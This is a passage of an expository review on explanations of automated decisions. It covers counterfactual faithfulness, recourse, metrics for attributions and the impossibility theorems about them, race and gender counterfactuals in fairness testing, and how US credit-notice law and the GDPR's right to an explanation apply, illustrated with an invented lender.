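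The counterfactual with impossible grades describes the network accurately, because the network would have made an average prediction for a student with a grade average of 8.4. A counterfactual can therefore be faithful and still describe a student who could not exist. Researchers use essentially the same search to make adversarial images, in which changes too small for people to notice cause a program to misclassify a picture. Wachter and colleagues concluded that an altered case has to be possible as well as close to the original.

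*Fair Recourse for All* (2026) lists the criteria now in common use. Validity means that the change really alters the system's output. The altered case should also have realistic values, stay close to the original, and involve only features that the person can feasibly change. Validity is the only one of these that concerns faithfulness. (The paper's word for realistic values is "plausibility", which elsewhere usually means that an explanation convinces people.)

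*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations from valid counterfactuals when testing language models on medical cases. A faithful explanation cites facts that support the model's current diagnosis. A valid counterfactual identifies a realistic change that would make a different diagnosis more appropriate. A model can be good at producing one and poor at producing the other, so the paper advises against combining them in a single score.

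### What happens inside the system

Counterfactual faithfulness is separate from whether an explanation convinces people and whether it describes the computation inside the system. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a table that lists the decision for each of the sixteen possible combinations of factors. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, so the same counterfactual statements about its decisions remain true, even though the computer now looks up answers instead of calculating them. A test that only changes inputs and observes decisions cannot distinguish the table from the formula.

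*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) acknowledges this limit. Its researchers cannot observe the computation behind a model's explanation, so they use a factor's visible influence on the answer as a proxy. They worry that a hidden bias may drive the answer while the model gives a respectable justification. The proxy is probably adequate for someone refused a loan, who wants to know how the lender would treat a corrected application. An engineer trying to predict how the system will behave on very different cases may need to examine the computation itself.

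### A corrected file and a changed life

When Doshi-Velez and Kortz imagine that an applicant's income increases, they do not say whether the lender has corrected a figure or the applicant has had a pay rise. A correction changes one entry in the file, but a pay rise may change others too. If the invented lender had wrongly recorded a short history, correcting it would lower the score to 5.5. If the applicant instead waits for the history to grow, the recent inquiries will also stop being recent, and the score will fall to 3.

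Wachter and colleagues deliberately hold everything else fixed when they change one factor. One reason is that their explanations can help people check their files for mistakes, and it is sensible to treat mistakes in different entries as independent. They also thought companies would find it extremely hard to build, and explain to the public, an accurate model of how one factor affects another. Their example was a diabetes predictor that uses a woman's age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. However, they allowed for explanations that change several factors together, such as income and career.

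*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) shows how such explanations can mislead people who use them as advice. In its example, a lender considers income and length of employment. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have secured the loan may find a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment, and be refused again. Another applicant who stays in the same job until they get a raise improves on both factors, and so needs less extra income than the explanation stated. The explanation describes the lender's model correctly in both cases, but using it as advice wrongly assumes that an applicant can change one factor without affecting the other.

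Barocas and colleagues identify three further assumptions, one of which is that the data can show which changes are comparable. To compare a change in income with a change in time in a job, the search scales each by the spread of its values in the data. One lender might treat $5,000 of income as equal to a year of employment and another might use $10,000, so the same person could get different advice from each. Neither figure reflects how hard either change would be for the applicant. Someone who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in their job six months longer would often do best to wait, unless they needed the loan immediately.

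Researchers have responded by restricting the search to changes that people can make, or by asking applicants how hard those changes would be for them. Barocas and colleagues reply that the same change is harder for some people than for others, and that applicants may not be able to describe all their constraints. To give good individual advice, a lender might need to know about someone's health, family and plans for further study. The applicant would then give up privacy to get an explanation meant to increase their control over their own life.

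Explanations also tend to leave out the applicant's goals other than getting the loan. Someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance should probably not stay just because a lender favors long employment. Omitting a factor can also mislead the applicant. Someone told to earn more and owe less may change jobs to do so, without knowing that the lender considers length of employment.

The remaining assumption is that the model is stable, responds to changes in each factor in a consistent direction, and produces only a yes or no. But lenders routinely retrain their models. A model might also favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over people who have spent five or more, so an applicant could stay too long. And a loan comes with an interest rate, so the decision is more than a yes or no. A lender that explains how to qualify has to choose which rate to explain,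 and could choose the one that earns it the most.

According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If the applicant makes the stated change, the lender has to grant the loan even if it has since retrained its model. This would protect applicants from the effects of retraining, but the promise would have to specify what else must stay the same. Otherwise, an applicant who raised their income by changing jobs would end up in a dispute with the lender over whether they had met the terms.

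Another response is to give people several explanations and let them choose. The refused applicant could learn that any one of three things would have secured the loan: a long history, low utilisation, or a file with neither the delinquency nor the inquiries. These options are short and useful, but if removing a problem never counts against anyone, they also reveal exactly when this lender refuses people. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist giving out enough explanations to expose their models. A company that gives out fewer can choose which ones people see. Searching for the easiest change may then hide that a decision depended largely on something the applicant cannot change, such as race.

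### Proxies and correlated factors

Wachter and colleagues noted that a counterfactual explanation that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because each explanation describes only some of the things a decision depends on. In the final version of their law-school example, the explanations for the two Black students changed their race to white and raised their exam scores, while those for the three white students changed only the exam scores. Anyone who saw only the white students' explanations might have concluded that the network ignored race.

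Proxies can also make a counterfactual question ambiguous. The invented lender does not record gender, so changing an applicant's gender can't affect the score directly. But suppose many women in its area have short credit histories because their husbands held the family accounts. A woman with this applicant's file might well have had a long history if she had been a man, and would then have got the loan. The answer to "Would the decision have been the same for a man?" is yes if the rest of the file stays fixed, but may be no if the file changes to show the credit history she would have had as a man.

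The second comparison is the basis of counterfactual fairness, a standard for judging predictions about people. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026), the tester switches the protected attribute, recalculates the person's other attributes, and checks whether the probability of each prediction stays the same. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) explains the recalculation with a loan example. Gender affects job opportunities, so the applicant's counterpart of another gender would probably have a different income. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) also argues that features shaped by a protected trait should change along with it, and calls this "fairness given the difference."

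Recalculating the rest of the file for a different gender requires a model of how gender affects credit histories, and people can reasonably disagree about that model. It also makes the lender partly responsible for disadvantages that others created. Keeping the rest of the file fixed avoids both problems, but it tests only whether the system responds to the gender entry itself. If the decision stays the same, the lender can say "changing the gender on your form would not have changed the decision", but not "gender played no part".

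### Race and gender as switches

Deciding what should stay fixed is harder with images. A test for gender bias needs a second version of a face with only the gender changed. Software can now generate one, but someone still has to decide whether the hairline, jaw and make-up should change with the gender or stay fixed.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful image of this kind. The image has to be realistic, very similar images have to get the same new classification, and the change has to follow the direction in which the classifier's decision actually shifts. Nobody can check these conditions directly for images, so the researchers use substitutes, such as the proportion of changed classifications that a separate classifier confirms. Even an image that met all three conditions might differ from the original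 in more than gender.

Some scholars think the comparison itself is the problem. Evidence of discrimination usually comes from audit studies. In the best-known one, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Courts have reasoned in a similar way. Phenomenal World (2019) discusses *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp*, an American ruling under which the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same.

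Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that "everything else the same" makes no sense for race. In the United States, race affects people's medical care before birth, where they live and what schooling they get. Someone who had been of another race all their life would not have the same file. She compares changing only a person's race to switching a country from Germany to Uruguay while keeping everything else about it the same.

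The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin had proposed getting around this by varying only the race that the decision-maker perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant approach in research on causal inference. Kohler-Hausmann objects that it treats race as a bodily mark, like freckles, that an employer could notice without reading the rest of the application differently. She defends the view that race is a system of social meanings that grew out of slavery, segregation and other institutions, and that those meanings affect how people interpret everything else about a candidate. She concludes that deciding whether an action is discriminatory requires an account of those meanings and a moral theory of what is fair, and that a counterfactual test cannot replace either.

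Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply similar reasoning to explanations of loan decisions. Nora, the applicant in their example, earns $40,000. "If Nora had earned $60,000, she would have got the loan" and "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have got the loan" look alike, but the second requires a view of what being Latina consists of. They argue that only a biological view of race fits the idea of switching race on and off, and they reject that view as scientifically outdated. They also point out that counterfactuals concern situations similar to the real one, and people who rank similarity differently can reach opposite verdicts. They advise stating these choices, including what stays fixed and why, before using the method.

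There are two main replies. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that audit studies change a signal of race, such as a name, and do not change anyone's race, even in imagination. If a candidate failed to get a job last week, nobody investigating discrimination asks how her whole life would have gone if she had been of another race. Weinberger thinks this view is compatible with race being a social construction, and accepts that deciding which signals count is partly a sociological and moral question. He also concedes that indirect proxies are harder to handle, as in redlining, where lenders avoid certain neighbourhoods.

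Mossé and colleagues accept that race can't vary independently of the things that make it up, but argue that it can still be a cause. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, for example from crimson to cyan, but the bird still pecked because the object was red. They similarly treat race as a summary of more specific facts, which may include appearance, ancestry and social position. On their account, race caused an outcome if changing those facts enough to change the person's race would have changed the outcome. This test works well only if different ways of making the change lead to nearly the same result. People still have to decide which facts make up race, but they have to state their decision explicitly.

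For an automated decision, the objection applies more to the conclusion than to the test. Changing the race, gender or first name recorded in a file is a well-defined operation, and the result is a fact about the system whatever race and gender are. The condition proposed by Mossé and colleagues is also easier to check on a program than on an employer. A tester can change the name, the neighbourhood and the school in separate copies of the file and compare the results. If all three changes shift the decision in the same way, the system can fairly be said to respond to race. If only the name change shifts it, the explanation should refer to the name.

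## How the two properties can be tested, and what limits are proved

The simplest test of an explanation written as a rule is how often the rule and the decision system agree on the same cases:

agreement = (cases where ỹ = ŷ) ÷ (all cases tested)

Here ŷ is the system's decision and ỹ is the rule's. The table applies this test to three rules for the invented lender. Each single change is a copy of the refused application with one adverse factor removed. The sixteen cases are all combinations of the factors.

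| Rule | This applicant | Single changes | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if D and I | Right | 0 of 4 | 11 of 16 |
| Refuse if H and U | Right | 4 of 4 | 15 of 16 |
| Approve everyone | Wrong | 2 of 4 | 13 of 16 |

The notice based on Shapley values, written as a rule, is "Refuse if D and I". This rule is wrong after every change to just one of the applicant's features, yet it agrees with the lender on 69% of all cases. "Approve everyone" agrees on 81%, although it is wrong about the applicant who asked for an explanation. Its score is high only because the lender refuses just 3 of the 16 possible combinations of features.

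The tester should require the rule to match the decision it explains, rather than counting that decision as one case among sixteen. The tester should also calculate agreement separately for refusals and approvals, then average the two rates. "Approve everyone" matches none of the refusals and all of the approvals, so it averages 50%, as does any other rule that ignores the application. "Refuse if D and I" averages 55%, and "Refuse if H and U" averages 96%.

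Which cases to test also depends on what the reader will do with the explanation. Someone who hopes that one entry in their file is wrong needs a test of single changes, and "Refuse if H and U" makes no errors on those. Its only error is on the file with neither the delinquency nor the inquiries, so an applicant who can clear both needs a test that includes pairs of changes.

### Scoring a list of factors

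Many explanations are lists of factors, which do not directly predict any decision. Researchers usually test them by altering the listed factors and observing how the score changes. Shanklin and colleagues compare three well-known metrics of this kind.

Infidelity applies to feature attributions, which give each factor a number:

infidelity = E[ (φ · p − [s(x) − s(x − p)])² ]

Here s is the score, p is a random change to the input, and φ · p is the fall in the score that the attribution predicts for that change. The square brackets contain the actual fall. A lower result is better, and zero means that every prediction was exact.

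Which explanation has the lower infidelity depends on which changes the tester tries. Suppose p removes one of the applicant's four adverse factors at random. Removing the short history or the high utilisation lowers the score by 4, removing the delinquency lowers it by 3, and removing the inquiries lowers it by 2.5. The Shapley values predict a fall of 2 for each of the first two factors, so their infidelity is 2. The narrow version of LIME predicts about 3.6 for each, and its infidelity is only about 0.07. But if p removes all four factors at once, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 9.5 and have zero infidelity, while LIME predicts a fall of 12.8 and has an infidelity of about 11.

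The other two metrics apply to a selected set of factors, R:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A low sufficiency figure means the selected factors alone nearly produce the score, and a high comprehensiveness figure means the score depends heavily on them. Both metrics come from research on text, where the tester deletes words and s is the probability of the model's original answer. For the loan, removing a factor means replacing it with its favourable value.

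| Factors named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| H and U | 5.5 | 4 |
| D and I | 4 | 5.5 |
| H and D | 6.5 | 7 |

The delinquency and the inquiries have the best sufficiency of any pair. Pairing the delinquency with either the short history or high utilisation gives the best comprehensiveness. An attribution with zero infidelity for single changes would rank the short history and high utilisation highest, but that pair has the worst comprehensiveness of any pair, because removing the second of the two adds nothing.

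### Why the metrics disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the conflict can be complete. They construct a score with four factors and three attributions of the same output, and each attribution comes first on a different metric:

| Attribution | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

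The score in their example never falls when a factor is added, so the conflict does not depend on a strangely behaved model.

They consider three possible reasons for such conflicts. People may disagree about what faithfulness means, the metrics may measure the same thing with different errors, or the requirement may leave open choices that each metric makes differently. They argue for the third. They rewrite eight metrics in a common form and find that the metrics differ in which altered cases the tester examines, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how the tester combines the results. All eight judge accuracy by the model's scores. But a list of factors does not specify whether the decision depends on those factors, whether they are enough to produce it, or whether each changes the score by a certain amount. A tester has to decide which of these the explanation means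 before choosing a metric. They work through this choice for American credit notices.

Measurement error may still explain some of the disagreement. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how faithfulness metrics rank explanation methods for models that process documents. It found that the infidelity metric did not correlate with the others and did not reliably distinguish one method from another. Other pairs of metrics were moderately correlated. Metrics also disagree on explanations that language models write themselves. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found that two metrics gave conflicting results for 48% of a set of common-sense questions.

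Some metrics are also easy to pass. Sarpong and Commey describe one that checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the case's output and the reference output. Shapley values are defined to add up this way, so they pass even when they lead to a misleading notice like this applicant's.

The 2017 proposal is more specific about these choices than the word "faithfulness". It concerns what the decision would be if certain facts were different, so a suitable test changes those facts and compares the predicted decision with the actual one. Measuring changes in the score can help an engineer, but the score can change a lot without crossing the threshold and changing the decision.

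### Whether the same explanation goes with the same decision

Dasgupta and colleagues propose two measures that use real cases instead of altered ones. Consistency is the probability that another case with the same explanation gets the same decision. Sufficiency is the probability that another case gets the same decision if the explanation is true of it, even if that case received a different explanation. (This differs from the score-based metric of the same name.) In symbols, with f for the decision and e for the explanation:

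consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is true of x′ )

If all sixteen combinations are equally common, "a short history and high utilisation" has a sufficiency of 3/4, because it is true of four combinations and the lender refuses three of them. "A delinquency and many inquiries" has a sufficiency of 1/4. Adding the delinquency to the short history and high utilisation raises sufficiency to 1. For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision.

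Consistency is a weaker test. A lender that explains only its refusals gets perfect consistency whatever it writes, because everyone who receives a given explanation got the same decision. SHAP is also perfectly consistent, since adding up its values recovers the score. A notice that names only the top two factors is not, because four of the sixteen combinations have the delinquency and the inquiries as their top two, and the lender refuses only one of those four.

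To estimate either measure, a tester draws n cases. For each one, the tester finds the other cases in the sample that share its explanation, or of which the explanation is true, and calculates the proportion with the same decision. A case with no match counts as zero. The estimate is the average over the sample, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that

expected squared error ≤ 4/n + [ Σ p(π) × e^(−(n−1)q(π)) ]²

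where the sum runs over the possible explanations π, p(π) is the share of cases that receive π, and q(π) is the share that match it. The first term shrinks as the sample grows. The second covers explanations that are too rare to appear twice. If a lender uses only the six possible pairs of reasons, this bound keeps the typical error below 0.1 with about 400 applications. With many more explanations, the necessary sample grows roughly in proportion to their number.

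In experiments, the researchers used each decision tree as the explanation of its own predictions, so the true value of both measures was 1. For a tree with 2,048 endpoints, the estimate took 4,300 records to reach 0.9. On census data, the estimated consistency of SHAP was 0.02 because hardly any two people had identical values, and it rose to 0.95 when the researchers rounded the values coarsely. The paper proves that the measures can't be estimated reliably if no two explanations are ever the same, because a perfect explanation system can then look identical on any finite sample to one that scores only 0.5 on both measures.

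The more detailed and personal an explanation is, the harder it therefore is for an outsider to check from records. This is less of a problem for a tester who can rerun the system, because they can check what would happen to one applicant with low utilisation without needing a second applicant with the same letter.

### Altered cases that could not occur

Rerunning the system is also difficult because some altered copies don't describe a realistic person. For example, a tester can give a 22-year-old applicant fifteen years in the same job. The model will have had no such people in its training data, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Deleting words from a sentence or blacking out part of a photograph creates similar problems. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) criticises the common metrics because they do not check whether the altered inputs are unlike anything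 the model was trained on. A large fall in the score may mean that the deleted factor was important, or only that the remaining input was unlike the training data.

Shapley values can depend on how a model treats impossible applicants, even before anyone tests them. Suppose a file records both monthly and annual income. In real files, annual income is always twelve times monthly income, but a common version of SHAP fills in missing factors independently, and so combines one person's monthly income with another's annual income. Two models that make the same decision about every possible applicant could therefore get different Shapley values. Günther and colleagues prove for a simple case, with two inputs that always match, that SHAP values then give no information about the model's behaviour on realistic cases. A dishonest lender could change how its model treats impossible applicants, and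 so alter its explanations without altering any real decision.

Most of the proposed remedies come from work on images. One, called ROAR, removes the supposedly important features from the data and retrains the model on the altered inputs, so it tests a different model from the one that made the decision. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, so *H-Sets* (2026) instead uses ROAD, which replaces the removed pixels with noisy estimates. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses an image generator to fill in what was removed.

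A lender could do the equivalent by replacing a value with one typical of similar applicants. This is a sensible test of claims about how the lender treats people in general, but it is less suitable for someone correcting an error. That person needs to know what the model does with their exact file once one entry changes, and the wrong entry may have made the original file unrealistic.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

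Some limits follow from the form of the explanation, so better metrics would not remove them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a person can infer from an attribution about how the model responds to changes near one case. Its main theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output over a reference group. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects, each factor's number depends only on that factor's effect. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a path from the reference case.

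Suppose a risk score depends only on income and the applicant earns £30,000. The Shapley value for income is the applicant's score minus the average score of the reference group. Two models can give the same score at £30,000 and the same average, even though the score falls as income rises above £30,000 in one and rises in the other, which is badly built. Income then has the same Shapley value in both models, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would lower the score.

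The theorem makes this general. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "more income lowers the score" and "more income raises it". Specificity is the chance that they keep the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that they reject it when the second is true, both in the worst case. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

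Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, so no way of reading the attribution guarantees a better combination than guessing.

The result has two main assumptions. First, the factor must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and the reference group must include some cases outside the range of interest. Second, the model must come from a family flexible enough to behave in any of the ways under consideration inside that range while following straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The proof adjusts the model far from the applicant until the attribution reaches any desired number, without changing the model's behaviour nearby.

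This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how attributions perform on models people actually train. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a factor would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the factor at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but none of the methods did well on images.

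Linear models escape the theorem, because the attributions then describe the model correctly. Gradients escape it for very small changes. The most useful escape for a loan applicant is to run the model on the changed inputs, which is what the Harvard group proposed. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate the cost for models whose output cannot change faster than a known rate L. If the output moves by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, the chance that n random queries detect this is

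1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, five queries have a 92% chance of detecting a 1% movement within a 5% change to one factor. Ten factors that may change together require roughly 20,000 queries, according to the paper. A claim about one factor can therefore be tested directly with few queries, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of factors that vary at once.

### Useful advice and stable advice

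People may also want explanations to be stable, so that two nearly identical applicants get nearly identical advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) show in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that this can conflict with giving advice that works. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that the person can make and would improve the outcome enough. If no such change is possible, the attribution may be anything. They call an attribution robust if small changes in the person's data never change it abruptly.

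Suppose a lender approves loans of up to three years or of at least seven, and refuses those in between. Applicants can change the length by up to two and a half years. Someone who asked for four years can get approval only by choosing a shorter loan, and someone who asked for six only by choosing a longer one. If the advice changes gradually between four years and six, some applicant in that range must be told to change nothing, and will be refused even though they could have changed the length enough to be approved.

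Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any reasonable measure of a good outcome, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. They assume that the measure depends only on the model's outputs and that people's data can vary along a line longer than the distance one person can move. The model can be as simple as a quadratic function. The result also applies to counterfactual explanations, because the difference between the original case and the altered one is itself a list of changes.

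Accurate advice is still possible under the theorem. A counterfactual explanation that gives the closest successful change is always recourse sensitive, and its only fault is that it may jump. For someone refused a loan, a jump seems much less harmful than advice that fails. The lender could also avoid choosing between the two properties by offering several options, such as "three years or less, or seven years or more". Fokkema and colleagues suggest sets of attributions for this reason, and they show that both properties can be achieved for certain restricted models, including linear ones.

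Some conflicts remain even when the inputs are restricted to a few fixed values. Amgoud and Cooper assume a finite number of possible cases, which covers the invented lender, and prove that no explanation method can satisfy any of seven combinations of conditions for every decision by every model. One combination requires a method always to find new values that guarantee a different decision whatever the remaining facts are. Such values exist for the refused applicant, because low utilisation guarantees approval whatever the other three factors are. Other decisions have no such guarantee, so an explanation may have to specify what must stay the same.

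### Explanations of models that could be anything

A true explanation can give the reader very little information about nearby cases. If a lender states that it would have approved an income of £45,000, the applicant will probably assume that £46,000 would be enough too. But the statement would still be true if the model approved £45,000 and refused £46,000.

Günther and colleagues formalize this worry in a set of theorems. Their definition of an informative explanation requires more than ruling out a single possible model. It considers every pattern of outputs that the model might give on a random sample of cases. An explanation is informative if there is a real chance of drawing a sample for which it rules out a pattern that the original decision alone did not.

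Without a limit on the model's complexity, the common methods fail this test:

- Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions, because a function can change direction immediately beside the case.
- SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of any depth, because a deep enough tree can fit any finite sample and still have the same values.
- Anchors with less than perfect precision are uninformative about such trees, because the exceptions could be anywhere.
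- Counterfactual explanations are uninformative about trees of any depth and about continuous functions, because they reveal the decision at only one other point.

Collecting more explanations does not help, as long as the number is finite and any anchors do not overlap.

A lender could make SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals informative about a decision tree by also stating a limit on the tree's depth. A perfect anchor is informative even without that limit, because it guarantees the same decision throughout a region. A counterfactual is too, if the lender can prove it is the closest one, because every smaller change must then leave the decision the same. Most search programs cannot prove this. They return a nearby case that gets a different decision, but they may have missed a closer one.

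These theorems concern only what a reader can conclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to later research. The theorems apply only to tabular data and assume that the reader knows nothing about the model beyond its general type. A lender can give applicants more information, for example by building its model so that a higher income never counts against anyone and telling them so. An applicant who is told "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" can then conclude that any higher income would also have been enough, if everything else stayed the same.

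### Requiring explanations some proportion of the time

Because faithfulness is measurable, Doshi-Velez and Kortz suggested that regulators could require a system to be explainable "some proportion of the time", or only in certain contexts. The system could then use more complex logic for the few cases that need it. If a model without explanations made fewer errors overall, they thought it might be enough to monitor whether its errors affected protected groups.

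A high overall pass rate can hide failures in the cases that matter most. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and refuses 100. If its explanations pass a faithfulness test for all 900 approvals and 50 of the refusals, its pass rate is 95%, but half of the people it refused got a misleading explanation. A useful rule would need a separate minimum pass rate for refusals, and probably for each protected group.

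The rate also changes with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured how often explanations failed a faithfulness test, averaged over many models. SHAP and LIME each failed 6% of the time on house-price data, but on wine-quality data SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. Dasgupta and colleagues divided one census dataset into two populations and found that anchors had the highest consistency in one and SHAP in the other. A software company's pass rate on one lender's customers is therefore weak evidence of its pass rate on another's, and a lender would need to repeat the test as its applicants change.

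Whether anyone can enforce such a rule depends on their access to the system. A regulator who can run the model could test about 460 randomly chosen refusals and, if the true rate were around 95%, estimate it to within about two percentage points. Applicants who can only compare their own decisions and explanations are in a much worse position. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied outsiders who pool this information and look for contradictions, and found that they can need an enormous number of queries when the system uses many inputs. If each explanation covers only a tiny neighbourhood, other people's cases will rarely fall inside it, so a false explanation may never be contradicted.

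The lender can check the simplest statements, such as "with low utilisation, you would have got the loan", by running its model once before sending the letter. It could do this for every refusal and correct any statement that fails, so it doesn't need to rely on a pass rate. A pass rate makes more sense for broad claims such as "we generally refuse people with a short history and high utilisation", which have exceptions and cover too many cases to check one by one.

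The exemption for decisions that are "too complex" to explain also looks too generous. If a lender's model approves anyone, changing a refused applicant's file to match that person's would have led to approval. So every refusal has a true counterfactual explanation, although it may be long or involve changes that nobody could make. A lender claiming the exemption could reasonably be required to show that it searched for a short, realistic explanation and found none.

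## What the law asks for, and whether the two properties supply it

American credit law requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons for the refusal. The duty dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, contains the details. The duty applies whether a loan officer or a program made the decision, and there is no exemption for decisions too complex to explain.

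In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, confirmed that lenders who use complex algorithms must give applicants accurate reasons, just as other lenders must. It withdrew this guidance in 2025 as part of a wider withdrawal. The legal effect was probably small. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the duty of accuracy rests on the statute and the official interpretation of Regulation B, neither of which changed. A new rule in April 2026 narrowed what counts as discrimination under Regulation B but did not change the notice requirements.

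### Principal reasons in American credit notices

Under the official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors it scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The invented lender therefore couldn't give low income as a reason for its refusal, because its formula does not use income.

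The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A refused applicant could get a letter that reads "Past delinquency. Number of recent inquiries." The letter is a local explanation because it names factors in one decision. But it implies so little about what would have happened with a different file that there is almost nothing to test for counterfactual faithfulness.

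The official interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons, but it gives two examples. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with applicants who only just passed, or compared with all applicants. These comparisons can produce different letters. For each factor, the table shows how many more risk points the invented applicant has than the average member of the comparison group. It assumes that the four problems occur independently. History and utilisation share a column because the formula adds points only when both are adverse.

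| Comparison group | Delinquency | Inquiries | History and utilisation together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All applicants, if half of them have each problem | 1.5 | 1.25 | 3 |
| All applicants, if one in five has each problem | 2.4 | 2 | 3.84 |

The highest approved score is 5.5, and everyone with that score has both a delinquency and many inquiries. The applicant does worse than them only on history and utilisation, so a letter giving two reasons would list those, and either is worth correcting on its own.

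When the lender compares an applicant with all applicants, it has to decide how to divide the points that history and utilisation jointly add. If it splits them equally and half of all applicants have each problem, history, utilisation and the delinquency tie at 1.5. If only one in five has each problem, history and utilisation get 1.92 each, and the letter names the delinquency and the inquiries. The reasons in an applicant's letter can therefore depend on how common each problem is among other applicants.

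### What the Wells Fargo procedure measures

The procedure from the Wells Fargo researchers uses Shapley values instead. It groups related inputs into factors that a letter can name, so that several measures of credit history become one reason, and then picks the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues worked out which test of faithfulness would rank letters in the same order as this procedure:

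1. Pick a random set of the applicant's factors and replace them with the values of an approved reference applicant.
2. Record how far the risk score falls.
3. Record what share of the reasons named in the letter was in the set.
4. Repeat this for many sets and calculate the correlation between the two records.

They prove that, among letters of the same length, the procedure always picks the one with the highest correlation, as long as the sets get the weights that make a regression like LIME's produce exact Shapley values. If the reference applicant has no adverse factors, a letter naming the delinquency and the inquiries has a correlation of 0.69, and one naming the short history and high utilisation has 0.43.

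Whether this is a good test depends on what "principal reasons" means. Splitting a joint effect stops the lender from counting the same 4 points in full against both history and utilisation. But Shanklin and colleagues argue that avoiding double counting supports the ranking only if the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the gap between the applicant and the reference. Regulation B doesn't require that reading, and since a lender need not state how much each factor contributed, the applicant never sees the shares.

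The purposes of the notices suggest other readings. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, which requires a letter to include any factor the lender would prefer to hide. The notices should also help people correct errors and improve their applications, which favours listing the factors whose correction would help most. Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that lenders must rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone, because that method gives no weight to either of two factors when each is enough on its own to trigger a penalty. They leave open how to treat joint effects.

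The conflict arises partly because a bare list has to serve every purpose at once. A lender could avoid much of the conflict by adding a sentence such as "With low utilisation, you would have got the loan", although Regulation B does not require one.

### A right to an explanation in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the regulation contained no binding right to an explanation, but the EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that it does contain such a right.

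An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which did not adequately explain the assessment. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its judgment in the case, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the algorithm alone is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The Harvard group also distinguished explaining a decision from publishing the system.

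The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. This is close to what the group meant by counterfactual faithfulness, but the Court described it as one suitable way to explain a decision and did not require it in every case. A company that follows the suggestion still has to choose which variations to report.

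The working group had hoped that explanations would let companies keep their trade secrets. The Court also allows for trade secrets, but a company must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A national law may not exempt trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

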